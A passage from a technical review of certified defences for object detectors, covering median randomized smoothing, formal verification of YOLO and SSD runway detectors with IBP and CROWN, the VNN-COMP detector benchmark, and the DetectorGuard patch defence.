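where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In the worst case, all the copies with other labels lie on the side towards which the attacker moves the image.

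Suppose 90% of the copies are labelled "dog" and σ is 0.25. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, a perturbation of size 0.25 leaves at least Φ(1.28 − 1) = 61% of the copies labelled "dog", so the vote stays the same. The guarantee holds for perturbations smaller than ε = 1.28 × 0.25 = 0.32, where the share could fall to 50%.

### Why averaging box coordinates gives weak bounds

A box edge is a number, so the obvious way to combine the noisy predictions is to average them. If the coordinate always lies between l and u, and its average over the noisy copies is g(x), a similar argument gives

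$$l + (u-l)\,\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right) \le g(x+\delta) \le l + (u-l)\,\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(m) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right), \qquad m = \frac{g(x)-l}{u-l}$$

If an image is 640 pixels wide and an edge's average position is 320, then with ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, ε/σ is 1.44 and the bounds are 48 and 592. The guarantee would be just as weak if every noisy copy put the edge at exactly 320, because the formula uses only the average. The bounds must also hold for a detector that puts the edge at 0 in half of the copies and at 640 in the other half.

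Chiang and colleagues add that the bound is weakest for edges near the middle of the image. Outliers also distort the mean. If the predicted edge is at 200 in nine copies and at 600 in one, the mean is 240, but the median is still 200.

### The percentile lemma

Chiang and colleagues therefore use the median. Let h_p(x) be the p-th percentile of a coordinate over the noisy copies, meaning the value that the coordinate stays below in a share p of them. Their lemma states that for every perturbation δ with an L2 size below ε,

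$$h_{\underline{p}}(x) \le h_p(x+\delta) \le h_{\overline{p}}(x), \qquad \underline{p} = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right), \quad \overline{p} = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

For the median, p is 0.5 and Φ⁻¹(p) is 0, so the two outer percentiles are Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ). With ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, these are Φ(−1.44) = 7.5% and Φ(1.44) = 92.5%. No perturbation of L2 norm at most 0.36 can move the median below the 7.5th percentile or above the 92.5th percentile of the predictions on noisy copies of the clean image.

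The proof turns the coordinate into a yes-or-no question and applies the classifier bound:

1. Let t be the 92.5th percentile on the clean image, and ask of each noisy copy whether the coordinate is at most t. The answer is yes for 92.5% of the copies.
2. By the classifier bound, the share of yes answers on the attacked image is at least Φ(1.44 − 1.44) = 50%.
3. At least half of the attacked image's copies therefore put the coordinate at or below t, so their median can't exceed t.
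4. The same argument with the 7.5th percentile gives the lower limit.

The width of the guarantee for the median depends on how much the noisy predictions vary. If the middle 85% of them place a box edge between 315 and 325, the median stays in that range, whereas the bound on the mean allowed anything from 48 to 592. The lemma also works for outputs with no maximum or minimum, for which the bound on the mean is useless.

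Chiang and colleagues cannot compute the exact percentiles of a detector's output, so they estimate them from 2,000 noisy copies of the input and add a safety margin. The number of samples below the true 92.5th percentile follows a binomial distribution, which they use to find the rank in the sorted list whose value lies above that percentile with 99.999% confidence. That rank is about 1,900, and the matching rank for the lower bound is about 100, so the certified range runs from roughly the 5th to the 95th percentile of the sample.

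The guarantee is statistical, unlike the deterministic bounds of formal verification. The 99.999% confidence level applies to each bound separately, so with 100 bounds on an image there is up to a 0.1% chance that at least one is wrong.

### Turning a list of boxes into a vector

The lemma covers one number at a time, but a detector outputs a list of boxes whose length and order can change from one noisy copy to the next. Suppose the list for a street scene starts with a dog, then a car, then a person. If one noisy copy misses the dog, the car moves up to first place, and its coordinates get mixed with the dog's coordinates from the other copies. To limit this, the pipeline sorts the boxes into separate bins:

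1. Make 2,000 copies of the image and add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 to each.
2. Pass each copy through a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise of that strength.
3. Run the detector on each copy, including its NMS step.
4. Put each box into a bin according to its class label and the cell of a 3 × 3 grid that contains its centre.
5. Sort the boxes within each bin by location, and fill empty places with ∞ so that every copy yields a vector of the same length.
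6. For each place in the vector, output the median over the 2,000 copies and take the lower and upper ranks as its bounds.

Chiang and colleagues treat the class label as a fifth coordinate and count it as certified only if its lower and upper bounds are equal. The denoiser doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the lemma holds for any function of the noisy image, including a denoiser followed by a detector.

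The pipeline records missing objects as ∞. If a dog appears in 40% of the noisy copies, more than half of its values are ∞, so the median is ∞ and the smoothed detector reports no dog. If the dog appears in 70%, the smoothed detector reports it, but the upper bound is ∞, so an attack might still remove it. The method can certify a box only if it appears in the same place in the vector in about 95% of the noisy copies.

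Taking the median of each coordinate separately can produce a box that the detector did not predict for any noisy copy. Suppose the detector places the left and right edges of an object at (10, 60), (20, 40) and (30, 50) in three noisy copies. The medians are 20 and 50, which match none of the three predictions. This does no harm when the predictions nearly agree, but it can give a poor box when they alternate between two interpretations of a scene.

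### The worst box within the bounds

Each of a box's four edges now has a lower and an upper bound. Chiang and colleagues call the box certifiably correct if its label is certified and every box within these bounds has an IoU with the true box above 0.5. They only need to check 16 boxes, those with each edge at one of its two limits, because the lowest IoU is at an end of each edge's range. As one edge moves while the others stay fixed, the IoU rises until that edge lines up with the true one and then falls. If the bounds are so wide that the left edge could pass the right one, the worst-case IoU is zero.

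Suppose the true box is 100 × 100 pixels and the bounds keep every edge within 10 pixels of its true position. The IoU is lowest when all four edges move inwards, which leaves an 80 × 80 box with an IoU of 6,400 / 10,000 = 0.64. Moving all four edges outwards gives 10,000 / 14,400 = 0.69, and shifting the whole box diagonally gives 8,100 / 11,900 = 0.68. If the edges can move by 15 pixels, the smallest box is 70 × 70 and its IoU is 0.49, which fails.

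For a square object, each edge can move by at most 14.6% of the side length. That is almost 15 pixels for the box above but less than 3 pixels for an object 20 pixels wide, so small objects are much harder to certify.

Certified recall is the number of certifiably correct boxes divided by the number of true objects. Certified precision is the same number divided by the maximum number of boxes the detector could output under any allowed perturbation. A false box that appears in only 6% of the noisy copies is absent from the clean output, but its lower bound is finite, so an attack might make it appear. If an image has ten true objects, two certified boxes and five such false boxes, certified recall is 2/10 and certified precision is 2/7. Certified AP combines the two measures, so it covers attacks that hide, mislabel, displace or invent objects.

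### What it achieves on COCO

Chiang and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 COCO images with YOLOv3 as the main detector, and did not retrain it. These are some of their results for ε = 0.36:

| Binning | Sorting | Denoiser | Clean AP50 | Certified AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Confidence | Yes | 17.6 | 1.2 |
| None | Location | Yes | 21.5 | 1.2 |
| Label | Location | Yes | 29.8 | 3.3 |
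| Grid cell | Location | Yes | 28.9 | 2.7 |
| Grid cell and label | Confidence | Yes | 30.3 | 4.0 |
| Grid cell and label | Location | Yes | 32.0 | 4.2 |
| Grid cell and label | Location | No | 9.5 | 0.4 |

Binning more than triples certified AP50 without any change to the detector, so much of the apparent disagreement between noisy copies without bins came from the order of the boxes. The denoiser matters even more, because YOLOv3 was not trained on such heavy noise.

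The certified AP50 of 4.2 understates how well the detector finds objects. At a confidence threshold of 0.8, the best version has a recall of 20.9% on clean images and a certified recall of 11.4%, so more than half of its correct boxes come with a guarantee. Precision drops further, from 91.9% on clean images to a certified 29.7%, so most of the loss comes from false boxes that the method can't rule out. Lowering the confidence threshold to 0.2 raises certified recall to 15.0% but halves certified precision.

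Certified AP is also a slight underestimate, because Chiang and colleagues evaluated only five confidence thresholds and used the area under the resulting steps. They did the same for the smoothed detector's clean AP.

In a separate test on the first 500 images, with a confidence threshold of 0.8, the guarantee weakened as the budget grew. At that threshold, precision on clean images was 89.3% and recall was 16.1%. The percentiles in the table come from the lemma, without the sampling correction.

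| L2 budget ε | Percentiles that bound the median | Certified precision | Certified recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 34.5 and 65.5 | 63.1% | 13.5% |
| 0.25 | 15.9 and 84.1 | 41.4% | 10.8% |
| 0.36 | 7.5 and 92.5 | 28.9% | 9.1% |
| 0.50 | 2.3 and 97.7 | 15.8% | 6.8% |

All these budgets are small. On a 640 × 480 image, an L2 perturbation of 0.36 spread evenly changes each pixel value by about a tenth of a grey level. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 size of up to 30 on the same image, more than 80 times as much. More noise would extend the guarantee to larger budgets but would also make the objects harder to detect.

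A better detector doesn't necessarily give a better guarantee. Before smoothing, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, an extension of it that also outlines each object, both beat YOLOv3, with AP50 of 50.5 and 51.3. After smoothing, they scored 29.9 and 30.5 on clean images, but their certified AP50 was only 1.5 and 1.7. This surprised Chiang and colleagues. One possible reason for the low certified scores is that these detectors produce more false boxes in a small share of the noisy copies, which lowers certified precision but hardly affects the clean output.

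Computation time is also a serious obstacle. A detector that takes 5 milliseconds per image would need 10 seconds to process 2,000 copies, far too long for a moving car. *LipSSD* cites this computation time as a reason smoothing is hard to deploy where delay matters.

### Is the bound loose, or was the attack weak?

A certified figure is a lower bound, so the smoothed detector may be much more robust than 4.2 suggests. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Detection as Regression* (2020) asked for an attack tailored to the defence to put the numbers in context. Chiang and colleagues responded with DAG, which pushes each object towards a wrong label. They ran 20 PGD steps and estimated the smoothed detector's gradient from five noisy copies of the image at each step. Recall fell by only 1.1%, and they concluded that the bound is probably quite loose.

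The guarantee probably understates the detector's actual robustness. The method bounds each edge separately, but a perturbation that pushes the left edge to its limit won't usually push the other three to theirs. It also bounds each box separately, although one budget covers the whole image. Massena and colleagues used this shared budget to get better guarantees for segmentation, but the median-smoothing pipeline ignores it. Finally, the lemma assumes the worst function that could produce the observed percentiles, and a real detector is unlikely to be that function.

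The attack was also weak. Five noisy copies give only a rough estimate of a gradient that depends on the whole distribution of noisy copies. DAG tries to change labels, but the low certified precision comes mostly from potential false boxes, which a fabrication attack would exploit. A better attack on recall would target objects that appear in slightly more than half of the noisy copies, since making them vanish from a few more copies would remove them from the output. The paper doesn't report how the same attack affects ordinary YOLOv3, so it isn't clear how much of the resistance comes from smoothing and how much from the tiny budget. Tiny budgets can still do damage; *LipSSD* found that an ordinary SSD lost most of its AP50 on runway images at L2 budgets well below 1.

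If the attack used a confidence threshold of 0.8, worst-case recall lies between the certified 11.4% and the roughly 20% that remained under DAG. The gap for AP could be much larger, because no one has used an attack to measure how many false boxes a perturbation can create.

### Bounding the overlap directly

Kumar and Goldstein measure the distance between two outputs as 1 − IoU instead of bounding each edge separately. They look for the smallest ball of outputs that contains at least half of the noisy predictions and use its centre as the smoothed output.

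Let R be a radius such that, for every allowed perturbation, more than half of the attacked image's noisy predictions stay within R of the clean image's centre. The smallest ball containing at least half of the attacked image's predictions then has a radius of at most R. It must share at least one prediction with the ball of radius R around the clean image's centre, so by the triangle inequality the two centres are at most 2R apart. Finding the exact centre can be computationally hard, so Kumar and Goldstein instead use the noisy prediction with the smallest median distance to the others, which raises the bound to 3R.

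They tested this on MTCNN, a face detector, with celebrity photographs and L2 budgets from 0.1 to 0.5. With σ set to half the budget, the median certified distance over 50 images stayed below 0.2, so for a typical image, the box under attack was guaranteed to have an IoU of at least 0.8 with the box on the clean image. With their settings, a certified distance of 0.2 requires about 99.95% of the noisy predictions to have an IoU of at least 0.93 with the smoothed box, which is plausible for large, clear faces.

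This result measures something different from the 4.2 AP50, even though it looks far better. The test covers one face box per image and compares it with the detector's own clean output, not with the true box. The reported figure is also a median, so up to half the images could have weaker guarantees. Extending the method to a street scene would require a distance between whole lists of boxes that also accounts for missed objects and false detections.

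### Has later work improved the guarantee?

Researchers have since improved almost every part of randomized smoothing, but mainly for classifiers or for models that output a single number.

A better denoiser looks like the most direct improvement, since removing the denoiser cut certified AP50 from 4.2 to 0.4. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are an obvious candidate. *Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025) placed one in front of DINOv2, a general-purpose image model. At a high noise level, the denoiser lowered clean performance by 14% to 33% on classification, segmentation and image retrieval, and by up to 57% on depth estimation. In one picture it removed a boat, which a detector would then miss. Low noise barely affected clean performance but left the model open to attacks that took the denoiser into account. The paper didn't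 test detection, and its high noise level may differ from the σ of 0.25 used on COCO.

Adapting the denoiser and the model to each other may help more than a larger denoiser. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains a classifier on the denoiser's most harmful errors and raises the classifier's certified accuracy. *Stochastic BIQA* (Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) applies median smoothing to networks that score image quality, and trains a small denoiser to keep the scores close to the originals. Larger denoisers were 10 to 100 times slower and gave almost the same results. The COCO pipeline used a standard denoiser and an unmodified detector, so training them together is an obvious next step.

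The number of detector runs is hard to reduce. At ε = 0.36, σ = 0.25 and 99.999% confidence, the binomial formula needs at least 148 samples to give any bound. With 200 samples, the upper bound is the second-largest value, so a box that two or more noisy copies miss can't be certified. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) uses about a hundredth as many samples for classifiers, but the same cut for a detector, from 2,000 runs to 20, would leave the exact bound with a confidence of only 79%. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation based on a locally linear approximation of the network, and certifies classifiers almost ten times faster. The approximation may not work for a complete detector, because NMS makes abrupt choices between boxes.

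*FS-IQA* (2025), another method for image quality, adds the noise to the network's features instead of the pixels. With this approach, a detector could run its backbone once and repeat only the detection modules. But the guarantee would cover changes to the features, so extending it to changes in the image would require a bound on how much the backbone can amplify them.

Other researchers have returned to the mean. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, show that it gives much better bounds if the defender also measures the variance C of the noisy predictions. An L2 perturbation of size R then moves the mean by at most

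$$\sqrt{C}\,\sqrt{e^{R^2/\sigma^2} - 1}$$

If the predicted position of a box edge has a standard deviation of 5 pixels at σ = 0.25, a perturbation of 0.36 can move its mean by at most 13 pixels, compared with 272 in the earlier example that used only the average. If the predictions were normally distributed, the median would move even less, by at most 7 pixels. Zhang and Frank tighten their bound further by measuring the smoothed model's gradient. In their experiments, they predict the rotation angle of handwritten digits, which always has a value. A box that vanishes in some noisy copies has the value ∞ there, so its mean and variance are useless.

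*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) groups similar outputs and smooths each group separately. Within a group, the method discards a chosen share of extreme values and averages the rest, which gives the mean if it discards nothing and approaches the median if it discards nearly everything. In a drone simulation, it cut collisions by 90% compared with earlier smoothing, which can average a path to the left of an obstacle with one to the right and send the drone straight into it. Averaging a detector's boxes poses a similar problem when they alternate between two interpretations, but the paper doesn't test detectors.

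Smoothing can also cover changes other than small L2 noise. With noise from a Laplace distribution, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* certifies 76.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, extend median smoothing to detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distance. They add noise of different strength to each sensor's data, and replace ε/σ in the lemma with

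$$\sqrt{r_{\text{camera}}^2 + r_{\text{LiDAR}}^2}$$

where each r is the largest change to that sensor's data, measured in L2, divided by the strength of the noise added to it. The attacker in this work rotates or shifts the car in front, which changes far more pixels than an L2 budget of 0.36 allows. Huang and colleagues therefore divide the range of angles or distances into many small steps, certify the scene at each one, and use smoothing to cover the gaps. In a driving simulator, they certified that the best system would detect the car under every tested rotation range. The result concerns one vehicle in simulated scenes and relies on an assumption about the gaps that they checked only by experiment.

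*Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to certifying a current detector. Its method estimates the range of the outputs under randomly drawn perturbations, verifies NMS within those ranges, and refines the result. The paper reports tighter lower bounds on IoU with far fewer samples than earlier methods, but its guarantee applies to perturbations drawn from a chosen distribution, whereas an attacker searches for the worst one. Li, Tian and colleagues found with Faster R-CNN that random noise can do far less damage than a computed attack.

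None of these papers reports a certified AP on COCO. In its 2026 review of certified detection, *LipSSD* still lists median smoothing as the only smoothing method for detectors. Chiang and colleagues suggested replacing fixed bins and sorting with a learned way to match boxes across noisy copies. Nobody appears to have tried this or rerun their pipeline with a newer detector trained on noisy images.

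## What can formal verification prove about a detector?

Formal verification analyses the arithmetic of the network itself, and a successful proof holds for every image in a stated set. Randomized smoothing instead certifies a modified detector and leaves a small chance that a bound is wrong. Researchers have proved that some detectors still find a runway when the whole image becomes noticeably brighter or darker. Proofs against independent changes to every pixel have needed much simpler networks. Almost all of this verification work concerns images with a single object.

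### Carrying ranges through the network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces each pixel value with a range. Under an L∞ budget of 0.1, a pixel value of 0.5 becomes the range from 0.4 to 0.6. Layer by layer, IBP then computes a range that is certain to contain each neuron's value, up to and including the outputs. If even the worst values in the output ranges satisfy the property, the proof is complete.

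For a linear layer with weights W and bias b, IBP describes each range by its midpoint m and half-width r:

$$m' = Wm + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses this form. The absolute value makes every term widen the range. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so IBP applies it to both ends of the range. The calculation takes little compute. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) states that computing the bounds takes the equivalent of two forward passes.

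Suppose two pixels x₁ and x₂ both range from 0.4 to 0.6 and feed two neurons:

$$a = x_1 + x_2, \qquad b = x_1 - x_2 + 1$$

Both neurons range from 0.8 to 1.2, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. If the next layer computes a + b, IBP adds the endpoints and gets a range of 1.6 to 2.4. But a + b equals 2x₁ + 1, which lies between 1.8 and 2.2. IBP's range is twice as wide as the true range because a is largest when x₂ is high and b is largest when x₂ is low, and IBP doesn't account for both depending on the same pixel.

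The error compounds with depth. In a network that repeats this pattern of sums and differences, the true ranges double every two layers, but IBP's ranges double every layer, so after ten layers they are 32 times too wide.

CROWN avoids much of this by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the pixels. In the example, it would keep the formula 2x₁ + 1 and find the exact range. It still has to approximate ReLU wherever a neuron's range includes zero. For an input between −1 and 1, for instance, it can use the line (x + 1)/2 as an upper bound on ReLU(x). If the bounds are still too loose, a verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, such as "this neuron is positive" and "this neuron is negative", and proves each one separately. The number of cases can grow very quickly.

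### From ranges of boxes to a worst-case IoU

A verified range for each edge of a box doesn't by itself show that the box is good enough. In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) worked out how to turn these ranges into a guaranteed IoU, a method they presented in 2025 as VerifIoU.

The obvious way to bound the IoU is to apply interval arithmetic to each step of its formula. If the true box is 100 × 100 pixels and each edge of the predicted box is within 10 pixels of the true edge, the predicted area is between 6,400 and 14,400 and the overlap is between 6,400 and 10,000. The union is the sum of the two areas minus the overlap, so interval arithmetic gives it a range of 6,400 to 18,000. The resulting bounds on the IoU are 6,400/18,000 ≈ 0.36 and 10,000/6,400 ≈ 1.56.

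The upper bound is impossible because IoU can't exceed 1. The lower bound can't occur either, because it treats the predicted box as 80 pixels wide when computing the overlap and 120 pixels wide when computing the area. The true minimum IoU is 0.64, so the box passes the usual threshold of 0.5, but the interval calculation can't prove it.

Cohen and colleagues found the exact minimum IoU by comparing the 16 boxes that have each edge at one end of its range, the same check Chiang and colleagues used in median smoothing. The IoU is highest when each edge is at its true position, or as close to it as its range allows.

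They tested the method on two small convolutional networks that output just four coordinates, with no class or confidence score. One network locates a handwritten digit on a 90 × 90 black background. The other locates a runway in 256 × 256 images from LARD, the dataset of simulated landing approaches. For each dataset they analysed 40 images under three kinds of change:

- White noise changes every pixel value independently by up to ε, which is the usual L∞ attack.
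- A brightness change adds the same amount to every value.
- A contrast change multiplies every value by the same factor.

The table shows the percentage of boxes with a guaranteed IoU of at least 0.5, using CROWN to get the ranges for the edges.

| Dataset | Change | Budget | Interval arithmetic on IoU | Exact IoU extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | White noise | 0.0002 | 97.4 | 100 |
| Digits | White noise | 0.0004 | 0 | 66.6 |
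| Digits | Brightness | 0.001 | 17.9 | 92.3 |
| Runways | White noise | 0.0004 | 25.0 | 97.2 |
| Runways | White noise | 0.0006 | 2.8 | 75.0 |
| Runways | White noise | 0.0008 | 0 | 27.8 |
| Runways | Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8 | 94.4 |
| Runways | Brightness | 0.008 | 11.1 | 66.7 |
| Runways | Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1 | 82.5 |
| Runways | Contrast | 0.03 | 13.4 | 38.1 |

Using the exact extremes makes a large difference and adds almost no computing time, since the network takes up nearly all of it. The bounds on the network matter just as much. With plain IBP through the layers, Cohen and colleagues could not certify any boxes. At a noise level of 0.0004, CROWN certified 97.2% of the runways, while a hybrid of IBP and CROWN that needs less computation certified 8.3%.

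The noise budgets are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.0004 is a tenth of a grey level and almost 80 times smaller than 8/255. An attacker who has to deliver an ordinary 8-bit image can't make a change that small, so these proofs have little bearing on real attacks. The brightness budgets are about ten times larger because a brightness change has only one unknown, while noise on a 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608.

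Distant runways were the hardest to certify. Under a brightness change of 0.002, the guaranteed IoU fell as low as 0.34 on one image taken far from the runway. A landing system may also need a second network to find the runway's corners within the box. Cohen and colleagues combined their results with another team's proofs for such a network. Those proofs covered every test image only up to a noise level of 10⁻⁸, so the guarantee for the whole system was limited to that level too.

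### Proofs for SSD and YOLO

SSD and the older YOLO models predict how to shift and stretch default boxes instead of predicting edge positions directly. Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026) point out in *IoUCert* that converting these predictions to edges first makes the bounds looser.

Suppose the true box runs from 30 to 70 horizontally, and a verifier has shown that the predicted centre lies within 5 pixels of 50 and the predicted width within 4 pixels of 40. The left edge then lies between 23 and 37, and the right edge between 63 and 77. If the two edges are treated as independent, the box could be only 26 pixels wide, even though the width can't fall below 36. With the top and bottom edges exactly right, this gives a worst-case IoU of 0.65, but the true worst case is 0.77. IoUCert keeps the limits on centre and width and finds the exact lowest and highest IoU by checking at most 169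 combinations of critical points.

Verification also has to establish which box the detector will output. If one box's confidence lies between 0.6 and 0.9 and another's between 0.7 and 0.8, either could have the highest confidence. IoUCert therefore requires every box that might have the highest confidence to have the right class and a sufficient IoU. If the bounds are inconclusive, it splits the problem by branch and bound.

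Brückner and colleagues tested 50 correctly detected images per network. The YOLOv2 model is a simplified one trained on PASCAL VOC, and the others detect runways in LARD. These are the numbers of images for which they proved the detector robust to brightness changes:

| Detector | Input | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 128 × 128 | 45 | 40 | 9 | 0 |
| YOLOv2, simplified | 52 × 52 | 50 | 47 | 28 | 4 |
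| YOLOv3-tiny | 64 × 64 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 47 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 128 × 128 | 50 | 50 | 42 | 40 |

For nearly all the other images, the verifier found a brightness change that broke the detection, so most of these numbers are exact rather than lower bounds. It ran out of time on only three cases, all with SSD at ε = 0.5. The larger YOLOv3-tiny also withstood the strongest horizontal motion blur on 49 of the 50 images.

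These budgets are far larger than those of Cohen and colleagues, but the comparison is misleading because brightness, contrast and blur each have a single strength to vary, and the paper reports no result for independent noise on every pixel. Brückner and colleagues' bounds were more than 50% narrower than those from Cohen and colleagues' method, which they rebuilt inside the same verifier. But the tighter bounds take longer to compute, so total running times were about the same, and the tighter bounds were not the main reason for the success.

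Changing the networks helped much more. Max-pooling outputs the largest value in each window, which linear bounds can only approximate, so Brückner and colleagues replaced it with averaging. For YOLOv3-tiny at 64 × 64 and a brightness change of 0.3, they proved the detector robust on all 50 images with averaging, but on only 15 with max-pooling, where another 33 ran out of time. The AP50 of the two versions differed by only 0.3. Designing a detector for verification may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, but the proofs don't carry over to the original design.

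### The competition's YOLO benchmark

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, includes a detector among its shared test problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe it as a YOLOv2 with its backbone replaced by a much smaller network. It takes 52 × 52 colour images and predicts five boxes for each cell of a 13 × 13 grid, for a total of 845 boxes. Brückner and colleagues used the same benchmark for the YOLOv2 row above.

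The property to prove is that, for every allowed perturbation, at least one box still identifies the object with a confidence above a set threshold. This rules out the simplest way of hiding an object, but it covers only the raw output, so NMS could still delete the correct box in favour of a worse one. The attacker could also still add false boxes.

The tools reported these results on the 72 problems:

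| Tool | Reported as proved |
|---|---|
| NNV | 71 |
| α,β-CROWN | 61 |
| NeuralSAT | 52 |
| PyRAT | 40 |

No tool found a counterexample. The benchmark's description omits ε, so these numbers can't be compared with AP under attack at 4/255 or 8/255. The network had been adversarially trained, which probably made it easier to verify.

NNV's lead may overstate what it proved, because the tool has a mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees and may have used it here. On a separate benchmark of image classifiers, NNV reported 190 proofs, but 19 of them counted as wrong once the organisers allowed for tiny rounding errors in other tools' counterexamples. The 61 problems solved by α,β-CROWN, which had no incorrect results in the competition, are a safer measure of what tools could prove in 2025.

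The benchmark returned in 2026, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists proofs for 13 of the 15 problems numbered 57 to 71 and no answer for the other two. α,β-CROWN proved each of the 13 in under five seconds. Problems that remain unsolved after several years probably need better bounds, not just more time.

Two other benchmarks from 2025 show how much results depend on the choice of problem. On a small traffic-sign detector called CCTSDB-YOLO, where only two input numbers vary, the best tools settled all 39 problems with 11 proofs and 28 counterexamples. A benchmark from Collins Aerospace, probably the same as the "collins-yolo-robustness" set in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), has 1.2 million input values, about as many as a 640 × 640 colour image. The tools found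 counterexamples to all six of its problems. At this size, a counterexample is much easier to find than a proof, since one bad image is enough.

### Training a detector to be provable

Plain IBP failed on Cohen and colleagues' networks, but those networks had not been trained for it. In certified training, the developer computes the output ranges during training and minimises the worst-case loss over them. The network learns weights that keep the ranges narrow, so a method that needs little compute, such as IBP, can succeed. Cohen and colleagues suggested certified training as a next step for detectors.

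According to *LipSSD*, Nirala and Sarkar modified a YOLOv2 runway detector in *Towards Certified Object Detectors* (2025), then trained and certified it with IBP against L∞ perturbations on 128 × 128 crops from LARD. L∞ perturbations are closer to the usual threat model for attacks on detectors than brightness changes are. Brückner and colleagues nevertheless class the work with methods that were tested on toy models and don't scale to realistic detectors. Certified training may also make a detector worse at recognising objects, because it favours weights that keep IBP's ranges narrow.

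### How far are these networks from deployed detectors?

The number of parameters is a poor guide to the gap, and resolution, architecture and the number of objects matter more. Brückner and colleagues' SSD has 11.3 million parameters, and the layer sizes of Cohen and colleagues' runway network imply about 17 million, nearly all in one layer.

A 52 × 52 colour image has 8,112 values, while the 300 × 300 input of an ordinary SSD has 270,000. More pixels mean more neurons, and each neuron whose range includes zero may add another case to check. Verifying the 128 × 128 SSD at ε = 0.1 took an average of 12 minutes per image, even for a single unknown such as brightness. Newer YOLO models add attention layers and predict boxes without default shapes. Brückner and colleagues consider both features highly challenging for current verifiers.

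When an image contains several objects, a proof must also cover NMS and the competition between classes, which IoUCert leaves to future work. IoUCert keeps only the box with the highest confidence and presents this as a harmless simplification for single-object images. That holds for finding the runway, but the simplified detector still passes verification if an attack makes the full detector report a second, false runway with lower confidence.

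A proof also covers only the neighbourhood of one known image. Proving a detector robust on 50 test images doesn't guarantee anything about the next image from the camera, whose true box is unknown. A probabilistic certificate for a full YOLO pipeline would scale better, but Brückner and colleagues call the existing method unsound even for small models.

Runway detection avoids many of these difficulties. Each LARD image in these tests shows one runway, so the verifier can ignore NMS and the choice between classes. The images come from Google Earth, which gives researchers many views of the same runway under controlled conditions. Aircraft makers also have a strong reason to want proofs because they must convince regulators that a landing system is safe. They can start with ordinary changes in light or blur, which have few unknowns, before considering an attacker who controls every pixel.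 *LARD 2.0* (2026) extends the dataset to airports with several runways, where a verifier would also have to handle competing boxes.

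## How well can detectors be defended against patches?

A patch attack leaves the rest of the image clean, so covering the patch removes the whole attack. For a patch covering 1% of the image, the best certified defence built on this idea guarantees that about two thirds of the objects in PASCAL VOC can't be hidden if the patch must stay far from them, but fewer than a quarter if it may lie on them. Empirical defences do much better in ordinary tests, but most do badly once the attacker takes the defence into account. The best results under such adaptive attacks come from adversarial training that combines patches with faint noise.

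### Checking the boxes against a map of objects

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) presented the first certified defence against patches that hide objects. It runs an ordinary detector alongside an image classifier that maps where objects of any kind seem to be. If the map shows an object where the detector has drawn no box, the system raises an alert.

The map has to stay reliable when there is a patch in the image. In an ordinary network, a single feature can depend on most of the picture, so a patch in one corner can disturb nearly all of them. DetectorGuard's classifier computes each feature from a square of only 33 × 33 pixels. If the squares are r pixels wide and start s pixels apart, a patch p pixels wide can touch at most

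$$\left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

features along each axis. With a 32-pixel patch and squares 8 pixels apart, this is (32 + 33 − 1)/8 = 8. The patch can therefore corrupt at most 64 of the 2,304 features in a 416 × 416 image.

Each feature contributes a score for every class, and DetectorGuard raises negative scores to zero before adding them up. Suppose four features give "dog" scores of 5, 4, 6 and 5, for a total of 20, and the attacker controls the third. Without this step, the attacker could lower that score to −1,000 and cancel the rest. Because DetectorGuard counts any negative score as zero, the total can't fall below 14.

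DetectorGuard adds these scores over a sliding window, regardless of class, and marks the places where the total is high. It then clears the marks inside each of the detector's boxes and raises an alert if a dense cluster remains. It accepts any box that contains no marks, which keeps clean AP high even though the classifier misses many objects that a modern detector finds.

To certify an object, Xiang and Mittal go through these steps:

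1. Check that the system finds the object in the clean image.
2. Choose a position for the patch and set every class score from the features it touches to zero, which is the most damage the attacker can do to the map.
3. Rebuild the map and check whether a dense cluster of marks remains inside the object's true box.
4. Repeat this for every allowed position, and certify the object only if a cluster always remains.

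The proof holds however the detector behaves under attack. The cluster stays on the map, so either a detector box covers at least part of it or the system raises an alert.

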